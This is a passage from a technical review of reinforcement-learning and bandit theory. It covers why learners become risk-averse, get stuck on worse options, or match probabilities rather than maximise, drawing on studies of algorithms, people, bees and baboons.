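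The learner's utility is linear because it values each point equally and averages the points it receives, giving recent ones more weight. Yet it chooses as though the risky option's mean were lower by βσ²α/(2(2 − α)). In the example this reduction is 0.67, so the learner chooses as if an option worth 1.5 were worth 0.83. An agent that knew the true values but had a suitably curved utility function would apply the same reduction and, with the same β, choose the risky option just as often. We therefore can't tell from the long-run frequency of choices whether an agent dislikes risk or has sampled too little of the risky option.

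The learner's estimates of the risky option can also mislead a tester. They average 1.5, the correct value, when recorded once each time the learner tries the option, but only 0.62 when recorded on every trial, because low estimates persist for longer. More trials don't help while α is constant. If α shrinks as 1/n, the estimates converge and the share of risky choices rises towards 88%.

A larger β normally brings softmax choice closer to expected utility, but here it does so only up to a point, because a learner that chooses more strictly also returns less often to an option it has underrated. With α = 0.5, the best β is 1.5, and even then the learner picks the better option on only 59% of trials. With α = 0.1, the best β is 9.5, and the learner picks the better option on 91% of trials. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias, but they add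 that it also makes the learner persist for longer with options that really are poor.

The formula extends to any number of options, with a separate deduction for each that depends on how noisy its payoffs are. These deductions affect an agent that learns to state probabilities under the quadratic penalty, as in the quantum betting study. A bet of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, while bets further from 0.5 have more variable penalties. The hot stove effect therefore biases bets towards 0.5. For an event of probability 0.22, a softmax learner with α = 0.02 and β = 50 would bet about 0.26 most often in the long run. The agent that Piera and colleagues built was much less exposed to this bias because it averaged its returns and tried each of the 51 bets about 2,900 times through random choices alone.

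Plain averaging does not always prevent this bias, however. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied an epsilon-greedy learner that averages its returns and explores less and less over time. When it chooses between a sure payoff and a variable one with the same mean, and the variable payoffs are symmetric around that mean, the probability that it chooses the sure payoff approaches 1. The learner's average for the variable option changes quickly while it is above the sure payoff and hardly at all once it falls below, so it stays below nearly all the time.

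This preference doesn't lower the learner's expected return when the means are equal, but Haupt and Narayanan find that it can also last for a while when the variable option is better. They prove that two changes remove it when the means are equal. One gives more weight to returns from options that the learner was unlikely to choose, and the other adds a bonus to the estimate of any option it has rarely tried.

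### Learned risk aversion in simulated bees

In 1996, James March simulated learners that came to avoid risk because of how they sampled their options. *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) used the same idea to explain the behaviour of real bumblebees. In experiments by Leslie Real, blue flowers always held 2 microlitres of nectar, while a third of the yellow flowers held 6 and the rest were empty. Both colours averaged 2 microlitres, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to blue flowers. The usual explanation is that each extra microlitre is worth less to a bee than the last, which amounts to a curved utility function.

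Niv and colleagues gave their simulated bees a reward that increased linearly with nectar. A small neural network controlled each bee, and an evolutionary procedure selected the learning rules that led bees to gather the most nectar. The researchers then tested the bees on one flower type that always held 0.5 microlitres and another that held 1 microlitre half the time. The bees clearly preferred the steady flowers. Bees that had evolved among flowers with no variation did too, so the preference could not have evolved as a response to variable flowers.

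The evolved learning rates were around 0.8, so a single empty flower reduced a bee's estimate for that colour almost to zero. Niv and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, that a bee with any positive learning rate makes fewer than half its visits to the variable flower, and that higher rates reduce this share further. The softmax formula gives the same result when d = 0. Sampling is therefore sufficient to produce risk aversion in a learner of this kind, but real bees may avoid variable flowers for a different reason, because a curved utility function predicts the same preference.

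### Mixed evidence from people

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested 585 people online, 185 of them alone and 400 in groups of two to eight who could see each other's choices. They fitted a learning rate (α) and a softmax parameter (β) to each person's choices. In three of the four tasks, a risky option had the highest average payoff, and people with a higher α(β + 1) chose it less often, as the hot stove effect predicts. In the fourth task, where the risky option was worse, there was no clear relationship.

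The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fitted parameters and the risk-taking they predict come from the same people's choices. The model has no separate term for disliking risk, so someone who avoids risk for another reason could also end up with a high fitted α or β. Among people who played alone, α(β + 1) was also typically low, with a mean of 0.8 and a median of 0.3. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier acknowledge that the hot stove effect would be weak in such slow learners. Most participants still avoided the risky options, so something else probably contributed.

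Participants generally took more risks when they could see other people's choices. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier argue that this happens because copying occasionally leads someone who was disappointed by the risky option to try it again, and a good payoff can then correct the bad impression. But groups also took somewhat more risk in the task where the risky option was worse.

Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, studied choices in which an option's payoffs depend on a hidden state that changes over time. Their typical participant did not learn to avoid risk. People were more likely to repeat a risky choice after a win than after a loss, but even after a loss they were more likely to take the risk again than they were to switch to it after a safe choice. This persistence works against the hot stove effect because it gives people another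 payoff from an option that has just disappointed them. The result applies less directly to options with fixed payoffs, because people have more reason to return to a disappointing option when a bad payoff soon goes out of date.

Biele and colleagues explain the choices with a model in which people rely on small samples of experience from similar situations. In many experiments, relying on small samples would lead to the same choices as the hot stove effect. For example, if people choose between a sure 3 and a gamble that rarely yields 32 and otherwise yields 0, both would lead them to choose the sure 3. An early run of zeros drives people away from the gamble, and most small samples contain no 32.

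The choice between 4 with probability 0.8 and a sure 3 separates the hot stove effect from reliance on small samples. Most small samples make the risky option look better, while the hot stove effect favours the sure 3. In Barron and Erev's experiment, 63% of choices were risky, which suggests that reliance on small samples was stronger. Fujikawa found 48% in his replication and concludes that the two effects roughly cancelled out. He also cites a leading model of such choices, which combines small samples with extra weight on recent payoffs and predicts 54% risky choices.

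Fujikawa's individual results complicate his conclusion. Of the eight students who almost never chose the risky button, three clicked it only once, perhaps because it paid zero. But two never clicked it, so it can't have disappointed them. They may have been satisfied with the other button, which always paid 3.

### Seeing the payoffs of unchosen options

The hot stove effect depends on the learner seeing only the payoffs of the options it chooses. If it also sees the payoff of the option it didn't choose and updates both estimates on every trial, a low estimate lasts no longer than a high one. The estimates still fluctuate under a constant learning rate, but they are no longer too low on average. The table compares softmax learners in the earlier example, with d = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.5. Each figure is the long-run share of trials on which the learner picks the better, risky option.

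| β | True values known | Both payoffs seen | Only the chosen payoff seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 61% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 88% | 76% | 34% |
| 8 | 98% | 79% | 0.1% |

At β = 4, fluctuating estimates account for the drop from 88% to 76%, and selective sampling accounts for the much larger drop from 76% to 34%. Showing an agent both payoffs is therefore a good way to find out why it avoids risk. An agent with a curved utility function would keep avoiding the risky option, while one that had undersampled it would choose it more often.

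Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, compared the two kinds of feedback in an experiment with 101 people. Participants decided whether to collect honey from each of 16 varieties of cartoon bee. Collecting from a friendly variety earned them 2 cents, and collecting from a dangerous one cost them 10. One group learned nothing about the hives they avoided, while the other was told what would have happened. In a later test without feedback, the fully informed group chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the other group.

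Each variety of bee was always friendly or always dangerous, so bad luck played no part in this result. A bee was dangerous only if it had a particular combination of two features. People who saw only the results of their own choices tended to judge by one of the features, so they avoided many harmless bees and never discovered the mistake. Rich and Gureckis note that the original effect, with a single option whose payoffs vary by chance, has been "surprisingly difficult to produce in laboratory settings".

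They also ran a simulation to separate the effect of getting less feedback from the effect of getting a biased selection of it. One simulated learner received feedback only when it approached a bee, and it developed a lasting bias. Another received feedback on the same proportion of trials, chosen at random, and developed no such bias. A tester can use the same control with any learning agent.

Some departures from expected utility remain even with full feedback, when people see the payoff of the option they rejected as well as the one they chose. According to Fujikawa, experiments with full feedback provide the clearest evidence that people give too little weight to rare payoffs. These experiments eliminate the hot stove effect, but people can still rely on small samples.

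## Whether exploration leads to the best option

An agent that sees only the payoffs of its own choices can correct an underestimate of an option's value only by trying that option again. How often it retries options determines whether it settles on the best one and how much reward it loses by exploring.

### Agents that never explore

Suppose again that machine A pays 1 on 30% of plays and machine B on 60%. A greedy agent plays each machine once and then always plays the one with the higher average, breaking ties at random. There is a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) that A pays on its first play and B doesn't. A's average then always stays above B's average of 0, so the agent never plays B again.

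The agent can also get stuck on A if both machines start with a blank, which happens 28% of the time. It then picks at random until one of them pays, and stays with that machine for good. A pays first in a third of these cases, which adds about 9 percentage points to the share of agents that get stuck on it. At least 21% of greedy agents therefore play the worse machine forever. Greedy agents lose at least 0.064 a play on average, more than four times what an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 eventually loses per play.

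A longer trial period reduces the risk without removing it. If the agent first plays each machine five times, the chance that B yields five blanks while A pays at least once is still 0.9%. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of exploratory plays followed by greedy choice, there is a bandit problem on which expected regret grows linearly with the number of plays. The risk can still be worth taking when there are few plays. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) points out that exploration gives up some reward in every run, while greedy choice loses heavily only in the runs where it gets stuck on a worse machine.

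This agent learns nothing about B from playing A. In many problems, the agent knows how the options' rewards are related, for example that similar prices produce similar sales. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when greedy choice succeeds in such problems in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. Their agent has a finite list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. Each function gives an average reward for every option. On each round, the agent finds the function that best fits its data and plays the option with the highest average reward under that function.

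The outcome depends on whether the list contains a "decoy", a false reward function that makes a worse option look best but is correct about what that option pays. While the agent plays that option, its results match the decoy, so it has no reason to try anything else. For the two machines, "A pays 30% and B pays 10%" is a decoy. If the agent knows that the two payout rates add up to 90%, there is no decoy, because once it learns that A pays 30%, it also knows that B pays 60%.

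Slivkins and colleagues prove that without a decoy, a greedy agent's regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a decoy, an agent that starts by trying each option once has a positive probability of playing the decoy's option on every later round. That probability may be tiny, because their lower bound on it shrinks exponentially as the number of options grows or the competing functions get closer together. Success without a decoy does little to recommend greedy choice, because any method succeeds on such a problem if it drops an option once it is confident of that option's reward and confident that another option's reward is higher. Decoys are also common, so greedy choice fails on almost all problems in which rewards are a linear or polynomial function of the option, or change smoothly from one option to the next.

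A bet of 0.5 is a decoy under the quadratic penalty too, because its penalty is the same whether or not the event happens, so the agent can't learn the outcome from it. Suppose an agent infers outcomes from its penalties, starts with some other bet, and from then on bets the frequency it has observed. If the first two outcomes differ, that frequency is 0.5, and the agent bets 0.5 forever. For an event with probability 0.22, the first two outcomes differ with probability 2 × 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 34%. The agent that Piera and colleagues built can't get stuck this way, because half of its bets are random.

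When the cases an agent faces vary enough, it can learn which option is best for each even if it is greedy, meaning that it always picks the option that currently looks best. A doctor who underrates a treatment may still think it best for some patients, and so will keep collecting evidence about it. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that with two options and sufficiently varied cases, a greedy agent's regret grows as slowly as that of the best exploring methods. They also cite a study by Bietti and colleagues in which greedy choice beat a wide range of other methods on more than 400 of 524 datasets. Without enough variety, greedy choice fails with positive probability. Their method therefore starts greedy and begins to explore only if a statistical test shows that its estimates are not converging fast enough.

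### What exploration costs

Epsilon-greedy choice with a constant ε avoids getting stuck but pays for it indefinitely. Once the agent has identified the best option, its average loss per play is

ε × (average return of the best option − average return over all options).

For the two machines and ε = 0.1, this gives the same 0.015 as before, which is 2.5% of the best possible return. The quantum betting agent, with ε = 0.5, loses much more. For an event of probability 0.22, its random bets raise its average penalty from 0.172 to about 0.254. These random bets do not distort the study's result, which uses only the bets that look best to the agent.

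The remedy is to explore less and less without ever stopping. Herbert Robbins proposed a version of this in 1952, with experiments scheduled in advance, according to *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017). In an epsilon-greedy agent, ε has to fall towards zero slowly enough for the expected number of random picks to grow without limit. The table gives the reward lost to random picks alone over a million plays of the two machines, where t is the play number.

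| ε on play t | Random picks | Reward lost to them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| 1/√t | about 2,000 | 300 |
| 44/t (at most 1) | about 485 | 73 |
| 1/t | about 14 | 2 |
| 1/t² | about 1.6 | 0.25 |

The schedule 1/t² reduces random exploration too quickly. An agent makes fewer than two random picks on average, however long it plays, so some agents never return to B. With 1/t, every agent eventually returns, but the wait can be very long. An agent that wrongly favours A on play 1,000 has about a 71% chance of reaching play 2,000 without trying B at random.

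The figure of 44 comes from a rough calculation. Under a schedule of c/t, random picks alone give each machine about (c/2) ln t plays by play t. If the machines' true average returns differ by Δ, the chance that one machine's observed average is off by Δ/2 in the harmful direction after n plays is at most exp(−nΔ²/2), which here equals t^(−cΔ²/4). Total mistakes grow no faster than ln t if cΔ²/4 is at least 1, so c should be at least 4/Δ², or about 44 when Δ = 0.3. An agent would have to know Δ to choose this schedule. The schedule 1/√t doesn't require this, but it gives up more return in the long run.

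Two other methods adapt their exploration to the evidence. An agent that uses upper confidence bounds adds a bonus to each option's estimate and plays the option with the highest total. An option's bonus shrinks as the agent tries it and slowly grows while the agent doesn't, so the agent eventually tries every option again. Thompson sampling keeps a Bayesian posterior for each option's average return, draws one value at random from each posterior, and plays the option with the highest draw. An option that the agent has rarely tried has a wide posterior, so it sometimes produces the highest draw.

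No method can avoid the cost of exploration altogether. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* restates a theorem that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. It covers all methods whose regret grows more slowly than any power of n, the number of plays, on every problem. In the long run, none of them can have regret below C ln n, where C depends on the options. For the two machines,

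C = 0.3 / [0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4)] ≈ 1.63.

Over a million plays, the minimum loss is therefore about 23, equivalent to about 75 plays of the worse machine. An agent using the 1/t schedule loses only 2 through random picks, so it must lose the rest through mistaken greedy choices or do badly on some other problem.

### Policy-gradient learners and how fast they commit

Policy-gradient learners have no separate rule for exploring and keep no value estimates. They store a preference θ for each option and choose each option with probability π, proportional to exp(θ). After choosing option a and receiving return R, the simplest version makes two changes:

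- it adds η(1 − π(a))R to the preference for a;
- it subtracts ηπ(b)R from the preference for every other option b.

Here η is a learning rate. On average these changes move the preferences in the direction that raises expected return fastest. The agent explores only because its choices are random, and they become less random as it comes to favour one option. It will get stuck on that option if this happens too quickly.

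In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) made this precise with what they call the committal rate, which is how quickly an option's probability approaches 1 if the agent happens to choose that option on every trial. The chance that the agent chooses option A forever is the product of A's probabilities on all trials. This product is above zero only if the shortfalls 1 − π(A) have a finite sum. If the shortfall on trial t shrinks like 1/t, the sum is infinite, so the agent is certain to try another option eventually. If it shrinks exponentially, the agent may never try another option.

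The "natural" policy gradient commits too quickly. It adds ηR/π(a) to the preference for the chosen option and leaves the other preferences unchanged. Mei and colleagues assume returns without noise. In an example with such returns, option A always returns 0.3 and option B always returns 0.6, with η = 1 and equal starting preferences. Each choice of A raises its preference by at least 0.3, and after 100 choices of A in a row, B's probability is about 4 in 100 trillion. About 11% of such agents choose A on every trial, a figure found by multiplying A's probabilities over all trials.

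Under the simple update, 100 choices of A in a row would leave B with a probability of about 1.7%. The factor 1 − π(a) makes each change smaller as A's probability approaches 1, so B's probability shrinks only about as fast as 1/t, and the chance of choosing A forever is zero. The "normalised" gradient divides each update by its own length, so the steps stay the same size however certain the agent becomes. Mei and colleagues prove that an agent using either the natural or the normalised gradient has a positive probability of settling on any option, including the worst.

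Both methods were designed for speed. If the agent knows the exact gradient, their error shrinks exponentially, while the simple method's error shrinks only like 1/t. Mei and colleagues show that an agent that learns from its own samples, with no outside information about which option is better, either reaches the best option with probability 1, at a rate no better than 1/t, or learns faster but sometimes fails to reach it. One solution is to run several independent copies and keep the best. If each copy fails 20% of the time, all five out of five fail only 0.03% of the time. A tester should also train an agent from many random seeds, since they can't tell from a single run how often it locks onto a worse option.

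### Convergence at any learning rate

The simple update reaches the best option with probability 1, even with noisy returns, provided that no two options have the same average return. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved this for small constant learning rates in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant learning rate.

1. If the agent chooses an option only finitely often, that option's probabilities have a finite sum over all trials. Changes to its preference when the agent chooses something else are proportional to those probabilities, so the preference stays within limits.
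2. The agent can't end up choosing a single option forever. If it did, the other options' probabilities would have a finite sum, and so would the changes to the favourite's preference. All preferences would then stay within limits, every option would keep some minimum probability, and the agent would go on choosing all of them.
3. Suppose the agent chose the best option only finitely often. By the previous step, it would choose at least two others forever. The worst of these returns less than the agent's average, so its preference would tend to fall and could not pull far ahead of the best option's. But the agent could keep choosing it while abandoning the best option only if it did pull ahead without limit.
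4. The agent therefore chooses the best option infinitely often. That option returns more than the agent's average, and the resulting upward push on its preference eventually outweighs the noise.

A learner that eventually reaches the best option can take a very long time to do so. *Small steps no more* tested four options with average returns of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, using ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate (η). At η = 1 and η = 10, every run quickly reached the best option. After a million steps, one run at η = 100 and three runs at η = 1,000 were still far from it.

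A single lucky return can cause this. Suppose the agent starts with equal preferences at η = 100, chooses the second option and receives 0.15, one standard deviation above that option's average. Its preference for the second option is then 15 higher than for each of the others, and the probability that it next chooses any of the others is less than one in a million. Further choices of the second option usually raise its preference a little more, so the agent will probably choose nothing else for the next million steps.

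A poor start can have the same effect without any noise. With two options and the exact gradient, the difference between the preferences moves towards the better option by 2ηπ(1 − π)Δ per step, where π is that option's probability. If π starts near zero, the agent needs roughly 1/(2ηΔπ) steps, with π at its starting value, before it often chooses the better option. With η = 1 and Δ = 0.3, that is about 1,700 steps from π = 0.001 and 1.7 million from π = 0.000001. After 100,000 steps, an agent that started at π = 0.000001 would still appear to have settled on the worse option.

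Guaranteed convergence also does not imply low regret. According to *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), earlier work shows that regret can grow faster than logarithmically if the learning rate is larger than the difference between the options' average returns. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that a continuous-time version of the method converges at any fixed learning rate if there are no ties, but the proof of logarithmic regret requires a small learning rate. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) reports that, even for small learning rates, a later correction to the 2023 paper probably weakens its logarithmic limit on regret to a power of the logarithm.

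All of these guarantees assume that each option has its own preference. When options share parameters, raising one preference can change others, and the agent may settle on a worse option even if it knows the rewards exactly. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four options worth 9, 8, 7 and 6 and two adjustable weights, u and v. The preferences are −2v for the best option, v for the second best, −u for the third and 2u for the worst. From some starting points, the agent settles on the option worth 8, whatever its learning rate. It would have to lower v to favour the best option, but doing so would first make it choose the two worst options more often.

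A key condition for success is that some setting of the weights ranks the options in the order of their rewards, which no setting does in this example. Meeting this condition does not guarantee success. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, one setting of the weights reproduces the rewards exactly, but the agent still fails from some starting points.

### Rational agents that stop learning

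An agent can get stuck on an inferior option even when its learning rule has no defect. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who chooses among a fixed set of prices, follows Bayes' rule, and maximises expected profit over an endless future in which later profits count for less. This seller may settle on the wrong price and never discover the mistake, which economists call incomplete learning. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) extends the analysis to a much wider class of problems and shows that, under general conditions, the agent's beliefs always converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Whether it is optimal to learn everything depends on the problem.

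The two slot machines are enough to show why. Suppose an agent with discount factor γ knows that A pays on 30% of plays, and thinks it equally likely that B pays on 60% or never pays. One payout from B proves that B is good, and the agent then plays it forever. If q is the agent's current probability that B is good, trying B once more and returning to A after a blank changes the expected discounted total by

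0.6q − 0.3 + 0.6q × 0.3γ/(1 − γ).

The first two terms are the immediate gain or loss, and the last is the value of discovering a better machine. With γ = 0.9, trying B again is worthwhile if q is above 0.135. Successive blanks lower q from 0.5 to 0.286, 0.138 and 0.060, so the agent gives up on B after three. It then gets no more evidence about B, so it never tries it again. If B is good, the agent gives up on it with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%.

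| γ | Blanks before giving up | Chance of abandoning a good B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 6.4% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 7 | 0.16% |

A more patient agent is less likely to make the mistake, but the chance is never zero while γ is below 1.

The agent can even settle on a choice that teaches it nothing, although it is free to make others. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes a seller who can set any price p between 0.5 and 1.5 and knows that the probability of each customer buying is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. At a price of 1, half of all customers buy in both cases, so sales don't help the seller learn which case is true. A seller who gives the second case a probability of 2/3 and maximises expected revenue from the next customer will charge 1. The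 seller's belief then stays at 2/3 forever, and the seller loses 8% of the best possible revenue in the first case or 6% in the second.

Planning ahead would not necessarily help this short-sighted seller. Harrison and colleagues credit Andrew McLennan with showing in 1984 that a seller who plans optimally but discounts the future can also converge on the uninformative price. Harrison and colleagues give two modified versions of the short-sighted policy, both of which keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. For a related class of problems, Keskin and Zeevi show that an agent can avoid incomplete learning without deliberate exploration by limiting how much past data it uses.

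The Bayesian agent that gives up on a good machine B fails the standard of the best choice given full knowledge, since it loses 0.3 on every later play. It remains coherent and meets the standard of the best choice given its prior and the evidence, because no other plan has a higher expected discounted total. An epsilon-greedy agent facing the same machines is certain to discover that B is better, but it fails the second standard because it keeps making random choices that its evidence does not justify.

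A tester can check whether an agent that has stopped learning did so rationally. With γ = 0.9, the agent gives up on B while still assigning a 6% probability to B being good. If the tester makes B good in half the trials, as the agent's prior assumes, B should be good for about 6% of the agents that give up. A much higher share would mean that agents are giving up too early. If the tester makes B good every time, every agent that gives up will be wrong, even if it reasoned perfectly from its prior.

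## Learning rules that settle on something other than the prescribed rule

An agent that gives up on a good option has too little evidence about it. Other agents keep trying every option and gather enough evidence, but still settle on behavior that breaks the prescribed rule. The cause is the resting point of their update, the value at which its upward and downward changes cancel on average. This is the option's average return for an ordinary value estimate, but it can be a different value for other updates, in which case more data only brings the agent closer to that value.

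### Matching probabilities instead of maximising

Suppose a light appears on the left on 70% of trials and on the right on the others, and an agent earns a point for each correct prediction. The agent stores p, the probability with which it predicts left. It always sees where the light appears. After a left light it moves p a fraction α of the way towards 1, and after a right light it moves p the same fraction of the way towards 0. The expected change is

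0.7 × α(1 − p) − 0.3 × αp = α(0.7 − p).

On average, p rises when it is below 0.7 and falls when it is above. Each trial multiplies the average gap between p and 0.7 by 1 − α, so in the long run the agent predicts left on 70% of trials. Psychologists call this probability matching. The agent is then right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials, while a maximiser, which always predicts left, is right on 70%.

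The matching agent has learned the probability correctly. If it had to state a probability under the quadratic penalty, 0.7 would be the best answer. Its mistake is to use that number as the frequency of its choices. A tester who inferred the agent's probability from those frequencies would find no error, even though the agent's regret grows by 0.12 per trial.

A small change to the update moves the resting point. Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021), in *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding*, consider an agent that changes p only after a correct prediction. The expected change is then

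p × 0.7 × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.3 × αp = 0.4αp(1 − p),

which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. If α is small, nearly every such agent ends up always predicting left. Szlak and colleagues also allow versions in between, where an incorrect prediction changes p by some fraction of the full amount. These are the resting points for small α.

| Weight on incorrect predictions | Share of left predictions | Correct |
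|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 93% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 70% |

Szlak and colleagues fitted this family of updates to 77 people, who chose between pairs of shapes in nine conditions of 50 trials each. People ranged from full matching to full maximising, and each person's tendency was fairly stable across conditions. Fitted weights alone are weak evidence that people learn this way, but brain scans of 60 participants give some separate support. Midbrain activity followed disappointing outcomes more closely in people who matched more.

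### Why people match

How much people match probabilities depends on the task. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, gave participants large financial incentives, regular feedback and extensive training. Large proportions of them came to maximise in each of three experiments, and the incentives, feedback and training all contributed. But Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found strong evidence of matching even in a guessing game with real payoffs.

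Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave people and Guinea baboons closely matched tasks. With two shapes, rewarded on 70% and 30% of trials, only 5 of 20 people were maximising by the end of 240 trials. In a second experiment with 480 trials, 13 of 39 were. When a third shape made the task more complicated, more people maximised (12 of 20 in the shorter experiment and 26 of 39 in the longer one). The baboons, which worked for wheat pellets and had many more trials, all maximised with both two and three shapes.

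The individual results matter because a group can average 70% without anyone matching. If 40% of its members maximise and the rest choose at random, the average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. In the longer experiment with two shapes, Saldana and colleagues classed only 11 of the 39 people as matching.

Saldana and colleagues think people match because they are looking for a pattern in the random sequence. A third shape makes the search harder, so more people abandon it and maximise. The explanation also fits earlier findings that people who match closely when there is no pattern tend to do better when there is one. But Koehler and James objected that a person could keep choosing the better option until they found a pattern.

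Plonsky and colleagues proposed an answer to this objection. Someone looking for a pattern compares the present only with past trials that followed the same recent outcomes, and there may be few of those. A person who relies on three such trials and predicts the more common outcome among them will predict left 78.4% of the time. A person who relies on only one will predict left exactly 70% of the time.

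Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, fitted a learning model to the choices of 84 people to measure how much each cause contributed. They estimated that 85% of the participants searched for patterns, typically ones in which each outcome depended on the previous one or two. The search lowered performance by 6%, compared with 19% for exploration and 13% for giving extra weight to recent outcomes. On these estimates, pattern search isn't the main reason people fail to maximise.

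With more training, a pattern searcher should eventually behave differently from an agent whose learning rule settles at a 0.7 probability of predicting left. A person who considers the last two outcomes has four possible histories to learn about, and the left light follows each of them 70% of the time. With enough trials, that person will predict left after all four, while the matching agent will still predict left only 70% of the time. In the second half of Saldana and colleagues' longer experiment, people came to choose the better shape slightly more often, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), so it is unclear whether those who weren't maximising had settled or were still learning.

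Matching is also the best strategy when judged by a population's long-run growth. Saldana and colleagues describe a scenario by Brennan and Lo in which, each generation, there is a 0.7 probability that only those who make the first choice reproduce, and a 0.3 probability that only those who make the second do. If everyone makes the first choice, the population dies out as soon as that choice fails. If a fraction f makes it, long-run growth depends on 0.7 ln f + 0.3 ln(1 − f), which is highest when f equals the probability that the choice succeeds, 0.7. Lo and colleagues found that how much people randomised their choices varied with the payoff environment, as evolutionary models of this kind predict. Saldana and colleagues point out that the evolutionary account alone doesn't explain why other primates and children are more likely to maximise.

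### Updates that treat gains and losses differently

An agent that learns value estimates can also settle in the wrong place if good and bad surprises move its estimates by different amounts. Suppose a machine pays 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. The agent uses a learning rate of α⁺ when the return is above its estimate V, and α⁻ when the return is below it. The upward and downward changes cancel when

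pα⁺(1 − V) = (1 − p)α⁻V,

which gives

V = pα⁺ / [pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻].

If α⁻ is three times α⁺ and the machine pays half the time, V settles around 0.25 instead of 0.5. Constant learning rates also make the estimate fluctuate. Shrinking both rates in proportion removes the fluctuation but leaves V at 0.25, so the agent would still give up the machine for a sure payoff of 0.3. Seeing the payoffs of unchosen options wouldn't correct the estimate either, though it does help when an agent avoids risk because it has sampled too little.

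No utility function can explain all of this agent's preferences. Adding the same amount to every payoff adds that amount to V, and doubling every payoff doubles V. Only a linear utility function has both properties, under which the machine would be worth 0.5. The conflict with expected utility shows when the same agent, with α⁻ = 3α⁺, learns about four options.

| Option | Average payoff | Resting point of the estimate |
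|---|---|---|
| 6 for certain | 6 | 6 |
| 10 with probability 0.8 | 8 | 5.71 |
| 6 with probability 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 with probability 0.2 | 2 | 0.77 |

The agent prefers a sure 6 to an 80% chance of 10, but prefers a 20% chance of 10 to a 25% chance of 6. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. This also divides both expected utilities by four (taking the utility of 0 as zero), so it can't reverse their order. The agent has therefore broken the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that an agent that prefers one option to another still prefers it when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. The economist Maurice Allais criticised the axiom in 1953.

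Unequal learning rates would also ruin the bets of an agent like the one that Piera and colleagues built. Take an event of probability 0.22. An agent that bets less than 0.5 receives the larger penalty when the event happens, and giving that penalty three times the weight has the same effect as raising the probability to

(3 × 0.22) / (3 × 0.22 + 0.78) = 0.46.

The agent would therefore settle on a bet of 0.46. It would bet 0.5 on every event with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. For a horizontally polarised photon, its bets on the four outcomes of the SIC would be 0.50, 0.50, 0.26 and 0.26. They add up to 1.52, so a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against the agent no matter how long it trained.

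*Reference Points and Learning* (Beggs, 2015) gives the general result for a single repeated choice. Each return is a gain or loss relative to the current estimate, and a function, not necessarily linear, converts that gain or loss into a change in the estimate. If the learning rates shrink in the usual way and the function is reasonably well behaved, the estimate converges with probability 1 to the point where the average change is zero. When the learning rates for gains and losses differ, these limits give the preferences described by Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion.

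An agent settles on expected utility if it first uses the curve to convert its payoffs into utilities, and then compares them with the utility of its estimate. If it instead applies the curve to the difference between payoff and estimate, it generally settles on something else (exponential curves are the exception). The later version of the paper, *Reference Points and Learning* (Beggs, 2021), extends the result to Q-learning in tasks where actions have lasting consequences, provided that the agent keeps trying every action and a further technical condition holds. Beggs notes that these updates can't produce some known departures from expected utility, such as the "rank-dependent" preferences described by Menahem Yaari.

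Beggs treats the results as learned preferences that the agent acts on rationally. A tester who takes the payoffs as the agent's utilities would call the same behaviour a lasting bias. Which description fits depends on whether the payoffs measure everything that matters to the agent.

### Rats that show both biases and learning

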